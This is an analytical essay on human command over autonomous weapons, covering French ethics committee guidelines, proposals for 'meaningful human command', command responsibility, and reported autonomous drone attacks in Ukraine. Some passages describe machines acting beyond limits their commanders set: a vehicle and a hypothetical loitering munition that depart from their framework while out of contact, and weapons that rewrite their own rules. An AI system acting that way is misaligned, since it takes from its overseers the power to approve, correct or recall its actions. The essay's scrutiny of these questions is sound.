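How far machines can understand intent is disputed. In 2020 R. J. Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, went through the principles of mission command and answered "yes and no" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues change all four answers to yes, with two qualifications. The commander has only "functional confidence" in the machine's understanding, and its initiative is "functionally bounded". Both papers rule out mutual trust, because a commander may come to rely on a machine but it does not trust her. The more favourable answers rest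 largely on a fictional scenario, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". Software can already take an order in plain English, restate its purpose and propose a plan. Moving to the ford is a harder test, which a machine might also pass. But the commander can predict her captain partly because they trained in the same army and have much else in common, whereas with a machine she has only its test results, which are a good guide only to situations like those tested.

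A machine can refuse an order in a limited sense. Engineers can write a rule that stops a weapon from firing near a hospital, and a colonel can't get around it by intimidation. But whoever controls the software can delete the rule. A captain's refusal is a safeguard because it doesn't depend on the person who gave the order. An army could imitate this by preventing field commanders from changing the rules, but that wouldn't restrain the people who still could.

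Reporting is the easiest condition for a machine to satisfy. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, observes that a system's logs can record the information it used and the options it rejected, often more objectively than a person under fire could. But a record of how a system reached a result does not provide someone who must answer for it. No machine meets the condition of liability, for the reasons Sparrow gave. The article on the military decision-making process accepts that the public may be irrational to forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. It still defends the demand for a culprit, because a court can convict a commander but not a robot, and courts exist to protect people from arbitrary acts by the state.

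Armies need these conditions partly because people are unreliable. Punishment deters soldiers who might otherwise loot or panic, and a machine that never did either would need no deterrent. But the power to refuse also guards against the commander's failings, because a subordinate can refuse a criminal order that a perfectly reliable weapon would carry out. Punishment also matters to the victims, who are owed an answer whether or not it deters anybody.

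When a commander delegates to a captain, both can answer for what he does, and either can stop it. She may hand over just as much choice to a machine, but then nobody shares the responsibility with her. In the terms defined earlier, she has assigned a task without delegating authority.

### The French opinion of 2021

The French Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, bases its position on the same distinction. It defines delegation of authority as something a commander does with a lower commander, while a machine receives only "tasks". The committee calls a weapon a thing, which cannot be held responsible.

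It divides the weapons into two classes. A lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, can change its rules of operation, particularly its rules for attacking targets, beyond the framework people set for it. It can also compute decisions without a human commander having assessed the situation. A partially autonomous lethal weapon system, or PALWS, can do neither. The command first assesses the situation and then, on its own responsibility, assigns the system tasks that may include identifying, classifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and space. The system must also have safeguards that prevent the command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and to report.

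The committee rejects LAWS completely, partly because of a constitutional principle that English versions of the opinion call "liberty of action to dispose of the armed forces". Military leaders engage French forces under the authority of the president and the government, who must therefore be able to commit, redirect and recall them. A weapon that rewrote its own mission would be a part of the army that no elected person directed. It would also break the chain of command, the continuous line of authority from the president down to the soldier. The committee adds that nobody could be sure that such a weapon would comply with humanitarian law, and that using it would offend against the honour and dignity of soldiers.

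The constitutional argument is about who governs the army. It would also apply to a general who rewrote his own mission, and it would hold even if the weapon never harmed a civilian. But it is not an objection to a weapon that picks its targets within a framework its commanders chose.

Partially autonomous systems are acceptable to the committee under 25 guidelines, four of which keep the chain of command intact:

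- **Guideline 5:** the command must systematically evaluate the consequences of a system's lethal actions, and only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it.
- **Guideline 6:** the command must define a framework for each mission, covering the target, limits of space and time, constraints and rules of engagement. The system should never operate without a framework, or be capable of leaving it unless the chain of command intervenes.
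- **Guideline 7:** in an emergency the system's operators must alert the chain of command, which must explicitly approve any new framework.
- **Guideline 8:** one system should not be able to give another a mission outside the original framework without prior approval.

These rules still leave a great deal to the machine. The committee's example of existing technology is the Phalanx, a naval gun that detects, classifies and engages incoming threats without human intervention once the crew has switched it on. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, suggests that the partially autonomous class could include the Israeli Harop, which loiters before it attacks, and the Turkish Kargu-2. Under the American definition, many such weapons are autonomous rather than partially autonomous.

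Jeangène Vilmer, who sat on the committee, responds to the obvious complaint that France has renounced a weapon nobody wanted and so made the realistic ones respectable. He replies that the committee meant to direct attention to the weapons that matter, whose legitimacy depends on meeting its conditions. That is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it would reassure critics more if the conditions were binding. They are a consultative body's advice, and most are worded with "should".

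The boundary between the classes is also less firm than it looks. The committee admits that, in exceptional cases, a commander might accept a system overriding its specifications to gain an operational advantage. It also foresees partially autonomous systems whose software can change their rules during a mission, and says the chain of command must prevail. In such cases, the two classes differ more in whether someone approved what the machine does than in what it can do. The committee therefore wants technical safeguards as well as proper use.

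Guideline 5 also affects the power to refuse. If only the chain of command may cancel a mission, a weapon that called off its attack because soldiers were surrendering would exceed its authority, unless its commanders had made surrender a condition for stopping. So the committee would let a machine depart from its orders only where somebody had foreseen the need, although a captain may do so when the law requires it.

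### The opinion of 2025 and intense combat

The same committee returned to the subject in January 2025 with the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces*, which covers all military uses of artificial intelligence, including software that advises commanders. It calls evaluating risks and deciding whether to accept them "human prerogatives", and it describes human responsibility for designing, deploying and using these systems as inalienable. Commanders keep the right to depart from the system's result. If the result conflicts with a commander's intuition, the army must treat her doubt as legitimate, and she should check it whenever possible.

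Under the committee's sixth guideline, the acceptable amount of automation depends on circumstances, and commanders and their delegates should be able to adjust it. The committee wants forces to be able to leave some work to machines when fighting is intense, so that they can respond fast enough. This could happen during a saturation attack, which overwhelms defences by sheer numbers, or against an enemy who uses automated systems. The committee also wants decision-support tools robust enough to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" to a mentally overloaded commander.

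Letting circumstances set the standard may undermine the principle. Most of the killing happens in intense combat, and a right to depart from the system's result is of little use to someone who has four seconds to exercise it. An army in a desperate war can always cite its circumstances as an excuse.

The committee can answer, though, that a commander who raises the level of automation is herself evaluating and accepting a risk. She exercises the prerogative once for the whole engagement, instead of for each shot as she would in calmer conditions. MacIntosh justified the aircraft carrier's defences in much the same way. Both arguments work for a wave of missiles coming in over open sea, but much less well for a town where soldiers and residents are mixed together, however intense the fighting is. The opinion treats the two cases alike because it uses intensity as the test. A better test would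 be how much the commander can know in advance about what the system will strike.

The reporting rule has a similar weakness. The 2025 opinion lets people decide at the appropriate level as long as they report their decisions to the higher authority, which they may do afterwards. The earlier guideline 7 is stricter because it requires explicit approval of a new framework even in an emergency. The new opinion is presented as a continuation of the old one, so the stricter rule for weapons presumably still applies, but the committee does not explain how the two would work together in a saturation attack. The principle remains coherent if someone who understands what she is releasing makes a real decision about every increase in automation, but it would mean little if high automation became the normal setting for war.

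### Commanding without a live link

The French committee assumes that the chain of command can usually be reached. But enemy jamming can cut communications, and some systems act too fast for anyone to follow. Two proposals for preserving command in these conditions take almost opposite approaches.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system, much as a patient signs an advance care directive telling doctors which treatments to give or withhold once she can no longer decide. The commander would first rehearse with the system in simulation, helped by lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in an instant until she could follow each decision, and speed up an undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens. The directive would then state what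 the system can do, the conditions it is fit for, the missions it may perform, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, who is responsible for which function, and what records the system must keep.

Devitt holds the commander responsible only if she decided freely, knew the relevant facts, and was capable of the judgement. If her superiors gave her misleading or partial information, her signature on the form is no more valid than that of a patient whose doctors misled him. One problem with this demanding standard is that an army could relieve its commanders of blame by keeping them ignorant. Responsibility would then have to pass to whoever withheld the facts.

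Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few well-understood functions and that it will keep to the agreement. That removes one source of trouble, but the directives failed mainly because circumstances changed, and conditions change faster on a battlefield than in a patient. Devitt's less controversial examples are accordingly narrow, such as robots that search for trapped miners or a torpedo sent to disable a ship. The analogy also fails on consent, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, while a commander accepts them on behalf of strangers who were never asked.

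Hepworth and colleagues want to treat the machine more like a subordinate officer. Their "meaningful human command" applies mission command to machines, so the commander states her intent, sets limits, and lets the machine choose the means. They argue that "meaningful human control" suits autonomous systems poorly because constant supervision removes the advantage of their speed and depends on a radio link that the enemy can attack.

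They illustrate the idea with an unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded, unconscious soldier to hospital. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander picks the one with partial cover. She tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to notify her, but it has entered a dead zone and the message fails, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round and approves the detour, noting that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold for the sake of the larger mission.

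Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, and for an ambulance it probably is. But they intend the model for all military systems that use artificial intelligence, including weapons. Suppose a loitering munition has permission to search one valley, follows a convoy over the ridge and destroys it there while out of contact. It has left its framework without approval, which French guidelines 6 and 7 forbid. If the commander later finds that the trucks were carrying refugees, withholding her approval changes nothing. Later approval of a human subordinate has some force because the subordinate took a risk. The captain who left the bridge knew he might face a court martial if he was wrong. The vehicle could not be punished for its mistake, so only the commander could face the consequences.

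The two proposals require different kinds of orders. Devitt expects orders to machines to be more analytical than orders to people, with many more options and decision paths spelled out. That is closer to detailed command than to mission command, and Devitt notes in an account of the Falklands War that a detailed, phased plan nearly brought disaster on the British at Goose Green. Hepworth and colleagues avoid such rigidity by letting the machine interpret its orders, and would also let it divide a mission among other machines. The more it interprets, the less the commander can claim to have foreseen. Devitt's approach seems safer for weapons, since an error caused by rigidity usually means a missed target, though in defence it could also lead to the deaths of one's own troops.

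### Do soldiers already surrender the choice?

A sceptic may object that this overstates how much choice a human subordinate has. Someone else usually picks the target, refusing a lawful order is an offence, and a private who fires on command may exercise almost no choice. If so, very little is lost by replacing him with a machine.

Psychologists have found some support for this. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) reviews experiments in which volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander told the agent to give the victim painful electric shocks. The researchers measured each person's sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action, by asking how much time had passed between the action and its effect. People who feel they caused something tend to judge the interval shorter. Agents who followed orders had a weaker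 sense of agency than agents who chose freely, and commanders had a weaker sense of agency when they gave orders than when they delivered the shocks themselves. In a later study using brain scans, people who chose freely and acted themselves showed more activity in regions linked to empathy than people who chose freely but had someone else act.

So obedience seems to weaken the feeling of authorship at both ends of the chain of command. The participants were volunteers giving shocks in a laboratory, and trained soldiers in a war may respond differently. Even if they respond the same way, feeling less responsible doesn't make anyone less responsible, as Oimann and Salatino themselves insist. Under the rules that the French Defence Ethics Committee cites, a soldier who carries out a criminal order commits an offence whatever he felt at the time. He leaves the choice among lawful actions to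 his superior, but he still has a duty not to break the law.

The sceptic is right that few soldiers use this power, and that armies train them to act quickly and not to argue. The human safeguard is therefore weak, but it can still matter when spread over thousands of people, because a commander planning a massacre has to find enough of them willing to take part. With machines, she needs only the operators. The experiments also raise a concern about the commander herself. If giving orders to a person reduces her sense of authorship, giving them to a machine might reduce it further, although the volunteers rated themselves more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than when they gave them to another person.

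### Can command responsibility cover a machine?

International criminal law can already punish commanders for crimes they did not commit themselves. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable if she had actual control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine grew out of trials after the Second World War. In one of them, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. The prosecution presented no evidence that he had ordered the crimes or known of them, and he said that broken communications had left him unable to control his men. Oimann and Salatino use the case to show that people found the verdict unjust because Yamashita may have lacked knowledge and control, not because he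 felt no guilt.

Schulzke and others have proposed extending the doctrine of command responsibility to autonomous weapons. The parts about control and knowledge carry over fairly well. A commander who relaunches a weapon after learning that it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers resembles one who ignores reports of looting. But the doctrine makes a superior liable for a subordinate's crime, and a machine does not commit crimes. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that accidents with military artificial intelligence fall outside the definitions of war crimes when no human had the necessary intent or knowledge. The doctrine also requires a commander to punish offenders, but she cannot punish a machine, and grounding it or having engineers correct it is only maintenance.

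Experiments on public opinion have found a similar shortfall. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen put Sparrow's case of the bombed prisoners to people in Japan, Germany and the United States. Participants held a commander who sent a robot pilot at least as responsible as one who sent a human pilot, and in Germany and the United States more so. But they held the commander who sent the robot less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bombs. Oimann and Salatino infer that some of the blame that would have fallen on the pilot never reaches the commander. In their view, she is responsible for deploying the weapon, but not fully for what it did. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp reject this inference. They see no reason to assume that someone must bear as much blame for a robot's bombing as a human pilot would bear for the same act. Their objection is partly sound,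 since nobody is to blame when lightning kills someone, but an attack that a commander launched is not much like a lightning strike.

Filler regards any gap as the result of institutional choices, and compares the commander to the captain of an American warship. If the ship collides with another through negligence while the captain is asleep, the navy relieves her of command, because it was her job to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. In Filler's view, a commander who sets careful limits for a weapon has likewise delegated only execution, because she exercises her judgement in setting those limits. The comparison is persuasive about duty, but losing a command is a much lighter penalty than a conviction for killing prisoners, and the navy can impose it because it doesn't need to prove a crime.

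General declarations don't settle which kind of responsibility applies. The Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* quotes the Pentagon's 2020 principle that people "remain responsible for the development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of its systems, but the principle doesn't specify who is responsible or for what offence. Command responsibility can't fill that gap without pretending that the weapon is a soldier, and Oimann and Salatino warn that this pretence might help superiors shift blame onto it. A state could instead create a direct offence of recklessly deploying a weapon, which wouldn't require a guilty subordinate. That offence would cover the commander who ignored the warnings about ambulances but not one who took every reasonable precaution, so there could still be no one to prosecute in Sparrow's case.

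## Is choosing a target different from choosing how to attack it?

Mission command leaves subordinates free to choose their means, and under the French guidelines only the chain of command may change a mission's targets. Together they suggest a compromise in which people choose what to attack and machines choose how. Even Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, sees no new problem in a missile that finds its own way to a target a person has picked. The compromise works only if the two choices can be separated and the method matters less than the target.

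### The stages of an attack

A planned attack goes through roughly six stages. In this invented example, an army wants to delay a column of enemy tanks for two days.

| Stage | What has to be decided | What a machine could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To delay the tanks for two days | Little, though software can compare the likely results of different aims |
| Target | The road bridge, rather than the fuel depot or the tanks themselves | An object from a list, or one that it finds |
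| Weapon and method | A heavy bomb or a small one, at noon or at night | The weapon, the time and the direction |
| Approval | Whether the attack may go ahead | Nothing, as long as a person has to approve |
| Execution | How to carry out the strike as conditions change | The route and the final aim, and with an autonomous weapon also the target |
| Assessment | Whether the bridge is down, who was hurt, and whether to strike again | Whether the damage is sufficient, and whether to propose a second strike |

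In practice, choosing a target and choosing how to attack it belong to a longer chain of decisions. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the attack itself, and concludes that no single person makes the moral decision. Each order makes an earlier one more precise, using what people have learned since. A minister who approves a campaign against enemy supply lines has already partly decided what to attack, and a pilot who chooses which pier of a bridge to aim at makes the target more specific.

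The order of the stages can also change. In deliberate targeting, planners know beforehand that a target, such as a bridge, exists and where it is. In dynamic targeting, the targets turn up during the operation. When an autonomous weapon is used for dynamic targeting, the choice of the particular target moves from the second stage to the fifth, after approval.

### Two duties in Article 57

The law separates the choice of target from the choice of method. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. A separate clause requires them to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.

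The duty to verify a target is separate from the duty to attack it in a way that limits harm to civilians, and an officer can fulfil one while breaching the other. She might confirm from three sources that a bridge carries military traffic, then bomb it at noon on market day when she could have waited until night. Or she might use the most precise weapon available on a building that nobody has checked and that turns out to be a school.

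The separation is less useful to the compromise than it looks, because both duties fall on the same people. Article 57 doesn't treat the choice of method as a lesser task that planners may leave to whoever is available. It also makes target choice partly a way of reducing harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. So an officer who could stop the tanks equally well at the bridge or on an empty stretch of road must compare the two places much as she compares weapons.

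### The case for the line

The simplest argument for separating the two is that choosing a target settles who may be killed, whereas choosing a method serves an end that somebody has already set. On this view, once an officer has decided to destroy a bridge, finding the best angle of approach is a technical problem. Van Diggelen and colleagues similarly say that people make the moral decision when they launch a guided torpedo, and the torpedo only carries out that decision.

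But the argument about ends doesn't separate choosing a target from choosing how to attack it, because destroying the bridge is itself a means. The army wants to destroy it only to delay the tanks, and to delay the tanks only to win a battle. If a choice were technical because it served a higher end, choosing the target would be technical too.

A better defence appeals to intention. Moral philosophers have long distinguished harm that a person intends from harm that she merely foresees. When an army targets soldiers, it means to kill them, and it needs a reason that concerns them, such as their part in the fighting. When it destroys a bridge and kills a passing cyclist, the death doesn't serve its purpose, but the army must still show that the harm to bystanders was not excessive and that it took care to reduce it. Choosing a target therefore decides whom the army tries to kill, which seems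 graver than deciding what risks to impose on others.

In its 2019 note on targeting people, Article 36 gives another reason to distinguish the two choices. Those who decide on an attack can choose to spare someone who fits the description of a lawful target, and the group thinks it unacceptable to bind that discretion in advance with an algorithm. This resembles Leveringhaus's point about mercy. Choosing a fuse rarely offers a similar chance to spare someone.

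For bystanders, the choice of method can matter more than the choice of target. Van Diggelen and colleagues recount a situation described by an American colonel who served in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and there may be families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, go in and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. The first two options have the same target, but the choice between them determines whether any families inside are likely to survive and how much danger the soldiers will face. A rule that required people to choose targets but let machines choose methods would leave that choice to software.

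### The value of a bridge

An invented example shows how a moral judgement can be hidden inside a choice of method. The army has settled on the bridge and has two ways of attacking it. Option A, a heavy bomb at midday, has a 0.95 probability of success, and planners expect it to kill 6 civilians. Option B, a smaller weapon at night, has a 0.80 probability of success and 0.5 expected deaths, or one death on average in every two such attacks. The officer leaves the choice to software that gives each option a score:

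score = probability of success − λ × expected civilian deaths

The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the weight that the software gives to a civilian death. Option A scores 0.95 − 6λ and option B scores 0.80 − 0.5λ, so B wins when 5.5λ is greater than 0.15. That happens when λ exceeds 0.15/5.5, or about 0.027. If not attacking scores zero, the result changes with λ as follows:

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | What the software recommends |
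|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.795 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.775 | B |
| 2 | −11.05 | −0.20 | No attack |

Over a hundred similar attacks, option A would destroy about 95 bridges and kill about 600 civilians, while option B would destroy about 80 bridges and kill about 50. An army that always chose A would therefore destroy 15 more bridges and kill 550 more civilians, or roughly 37 for each extra bridge. Setting λ just below the threshold of 0.027 means accepting those deaths. No test of the bomb or survey of the bridge could establish whether they are acceptable, because that is a judgement about what destroying the bridge is worth.

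Whoever sets λ therefore helps decide who dies. If the commander sets it for each mission and understands what it implies, the machine carries out her judgement, much as MacIntosh's aircraft carrier carries out the decision to switch on its defences. But a programmer who needed a default value may have set it instead. If the software learned from officers' past choices, λ may not appear anywhere as a number, but the recommendations still imply a value, and perhaps nobody has considered whether it is right. If λ is high enough, the software also recommends against attacking at all, so its advice covers whether to attack as well as how.

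Choosing which options to compare is also a judgement. Suppose the army has time to try option B again if the first attempt fails, with the same chances as before. The probability of success rises to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.96, and expected deaths rise only to 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.6. Allowing two attempts with the smaller weapon is then better than the heavy bomb on both counts, whatever weight anyone gives to civilian lives. Software that compared only single attacks could still recommend the heavy bomb, and an officer who had set λ herself might not notice that the option of a second attempt was missing.

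A single score also fits the law badly, because the duty of precaution applies even to an attack that satisfies proportionality. Even if 6 deaths were not excessive for this bridge, the officer would still have to consider whether option B was feasible. She would also have to judge whether it remains feasible given that it is less likely to work, which the formula can't determine.

Defenders of such software can fairly reply that officers already make these trade-offs, often without admitting it, and that a written number is easier to inspect and correct than a hunch. That is a good reason to write λ down and hold a commander responsible for it, but not to let a machine or its manufacturer set its value.

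### Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded scheme

If neither choice is purely technical, a rule might instead vary the amount of human control with what is at stake. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose such a rule in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* and reject rules that treat every weapon alike. A ban on all autonomy would outlaw missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. The Dutch government's "wider loop", under which control at the planning stage is enough, would let a loitering weapon act for hours after conditions had changed.

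They want human control to serve three purposes. A person should be able to prevent disastrous errors, including ones no human would make, such as when an image classifier mistook a school bus for an ostrich. Someone should be in a position to answer in court if the weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. And decisions about people's lives should come from a moral agent. To serve these purposes, they adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

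- **Level 1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **Level 2:** a program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
- **Level 3:** a program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
- **Level 4:** a program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can override it.
- **Level 5:** a program selects and attacks in line with goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

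The required level of human control depends on the weapon's purpose, what it attacks, where it operates and how it works. Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree by consensus on exceptions, written as conditional rules. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects in a well-understood environment, level 4 is enough. Level 3 might be enough for a planned attack on a known target, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, because someone can still check whether the people there are wounded or surrendering. Loitering, learning and swarming are reasons for more control because they make weapons harder to predict.

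Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5, but they accept that a person can settle the targets in advance if the limits of space and time are tight enough. When a salvo of missiles divides up a line of tanks already identified by an operator, each missile seems to pick its own tank, but they place the attack at level 1 because the operator chose the whole line. They judge the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches a "kill box", an area marked out by an operator, and hits any suitable target it finds there. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, since otherwise the missile would be wasted, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think a link is missing between that belief and the choice of a particular vehicle. They admit that the case is borderline. An early version of the missile that worked only in this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan,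 and the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

The salvo and the kill box differ in how much the operator leaves undecided, which suggests that target choice comes in degrees. "That line of tanks" and "any tanks in that box" are both descriptions, and an operator who has watched the box for an hour and seen only tanks may know as much as one who has identified the line.

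The scheme makes finer distinctions than the simple compromise, but it focuses on who selects the target and launches the attack. None of the five levels specifies who weighs civilian deaths against the chance of success. An officer could satisfy level 1 by picking the bridge and giving the final order herself, even if software had compared the weapons using a λ she had never seen. The scheme therefore also needs a rule that a person must set the trade-off, or at least know what it is. Another problem is that the scheme requires consensus for every exception, so a single government could block the one for missile defences. States that rely on those defences would probably want their exceptions agreed before they accepted the default.

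### Inside an area: the reported attack near Bakhmut

Machines may already have chosen human targets in Ukraine, within an area that people had marked out. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, then searched for targets with onboard software and attacked Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. The developers called this "Terminator mode". Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports at least two deaths in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*.

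The humans fixed the area, the number of drones and the time of launch. They also influenced what the software would treat as a target by how they built and trained it. The machines chose which soldiers to attack, and when and where within the area. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways people can control a weapon: restricting how they use it, controlling the environment, and supervising it and intervening. With the link cut, people could no longer supervise the drones, so the outcome depended on the limits set at launch and on who was in the area.

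The claim comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with an interest in the product. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially says it doesn't field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* likewise reports that Ukrainian military officials say people still decide on lethal force. A government with that policy would have reason to keep quiet about a test that broke it, so its silence is weak evidence either way. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to check. The attack is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. It is also uncertain whether it was the first of its kind, given the United Nations report on the Kargu-2 in Libya.

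If the account is right, the morality of the attack depends on what the operators knew about who was in the field, which the account leaves out. Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If the operators had watched the field and knew that it held only enemy soldiers who were still fighting, then they had chosen all of those soldiers as targets, and the drones mainly determined which were attacked first. That is close to shelling a trench. But if the operators knew only that the field was on the enemy's side of the front, the drones determined whether a medic or a wounded man would die.

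Even on the more favourable version, drones differ from shells. A shell may kill a soldier who has thrown down his rifle, but a drone that searches for human figures may follow him. The law protects people who have clearly shown that they intend to surrender, and it forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A boast that everything in the field will be dead comes uncomfortably close to that. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme would almost certainly rule out the attack, because it combined a swarm, human targets and no supervision. They reject even the Brimstone's kill box, which involves less searching.

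Marking out an area also affects the people who live in it. Article 36 warns that if armies clear a zone so that machines can attack freely inside it, anyone who remains may have to show that he is not a target. The law instead treats someone whose status is in doubt as a civilian unless the attacker establishes otherwise. An old man who refuses to leave his farm does not become a combatant by staying inside the zone.

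### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed a nineteen-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Operators had sent the drone to the station, and it was to select its own target on the last stretch of the flight. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

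The evidence is better than for Bakhmut, although it comes mostly from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in wreckage from such drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images it steered by and the kinds of target it was trained to attack. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article did not include the wreckage of the drone that caused the deaths. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop.

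Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths and observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true but understates their choice, because they picked a particular petrol station in a city and sent explosives towards tanks of gas with people nearby. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use or purpose makes it a military one. If this one had no military role, the operators' choice was unlawful before the drone selected anything. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues, convicting them may still be difficult because international criminal law generally requires intent.

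The machine was supposed to choose a tank but never reached one, and three people died because it couldn't steer past a building. This is a problem for attempts to separate moral decisions from technical ones. Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make every moral decision in a military team, and give locomotion as an example of a task that a machine can safely do alone. That may be right over open sea, but in a city street a failure to turn can kill people.

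The case also shows a weakness in proposals to ban only autonomous weapons that target people, since such a ban would not have covered this drone, which was looking for propane tanks. Article 36 supports a ban on targeting people but considers it insufficient, partly because weapons aimed at objects also kill people inside or near those objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would have covered the drone, because it exempts weapons aimed at objects only if they are defensive.

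More cases may follow. Meduza reports that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and that Ukraine was testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, according to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. By late August nobody had reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

### How far the distinction holds

Choosing a target is different from choosing how to attack it. The law attaches a separate duty to each choice, and deciding whom to try to kill needs a different justification from deciding what risk to impose on others. An army that had to automate one of them would usually do less harm by automating the choice of method. But the distinction is a poor rule for dividing work between people and machines. If people had to choose the targets and machines could choose the methods, software could pick a heavy bomb that kills six civilians, but a weapon couldn't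 decide which of ten empty radar stations to hit first.

A more useful test is how much a decision leaves open about who will die. If an officer has confirmed that an area holds only lawful targets and has limited the weapon to that area for a few minutes, a machine that picks among them decides little, although it must still spare anyone who surrenders. If she has chosen the target but not how much harm to civilians is acceptable, the machine may decide a great deal. On this test, people should decide how much civilian harm is acceptable for a given military gain, as well as choose the target, and a machine may fill in details that don't affect anyone's survival. But it is hard to know beforehand which details those are. The people who programmed the drone in Zaporizhzhia to fly past a building probably didn't think they were deciding whether anyone lived.

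## Would it still be wrong if the machine chose better?

People are often poor judges of whom to kill. They panic, take revenge and misread what they see, and a rule that leaves the choice to them doesn't correct those failings. If a machine made fewer mistakes, and fewer civilians died as a result, anyone who still wanted a person to choose would need a reason that didn't depend on outcomes.

### Arkin's case for machines without fear

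The best-known case for letting machines choose starts from how soldiers behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the American roboticist Arkin cites a survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq that the US Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10 per cent reported that they had needlessly hit or kicked civilians or damaged their property. Seventeen per cent thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians, and violations were more common among those who had lost a member of their team.

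The survey covers kicks and broken property rather than unlawful killings, so it can't show how often soldiers kill the wrong people. It does support Arkin's more basic point that misconduct is linked to anger and grief, which a machine wouldn't feel. Arkin expects machines to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and gives six reasons. But several of these are reasons to take soldiers off the battlefield, which an army can do without letting a machine choose targets.

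| Advantage that Arkin expects | Would a weapon under remote human control share it? |
|---|---|
| It need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain | Yes, because the operator is out of danger too |
| It has better sensors than a person's eyes and ears | Yes, if the operator sees what they detect |
| It feels no fear or anger | Partly, since a safe operator can still be angry or bored |
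| It doesn't bend new evidence to fit what it expects | Not reliably |
| It combines information from many sources very fast | Partly, since software can combine it for a person, who then needs time to decide |
| It can watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes | Yes, and a camera could do this without a weapon |

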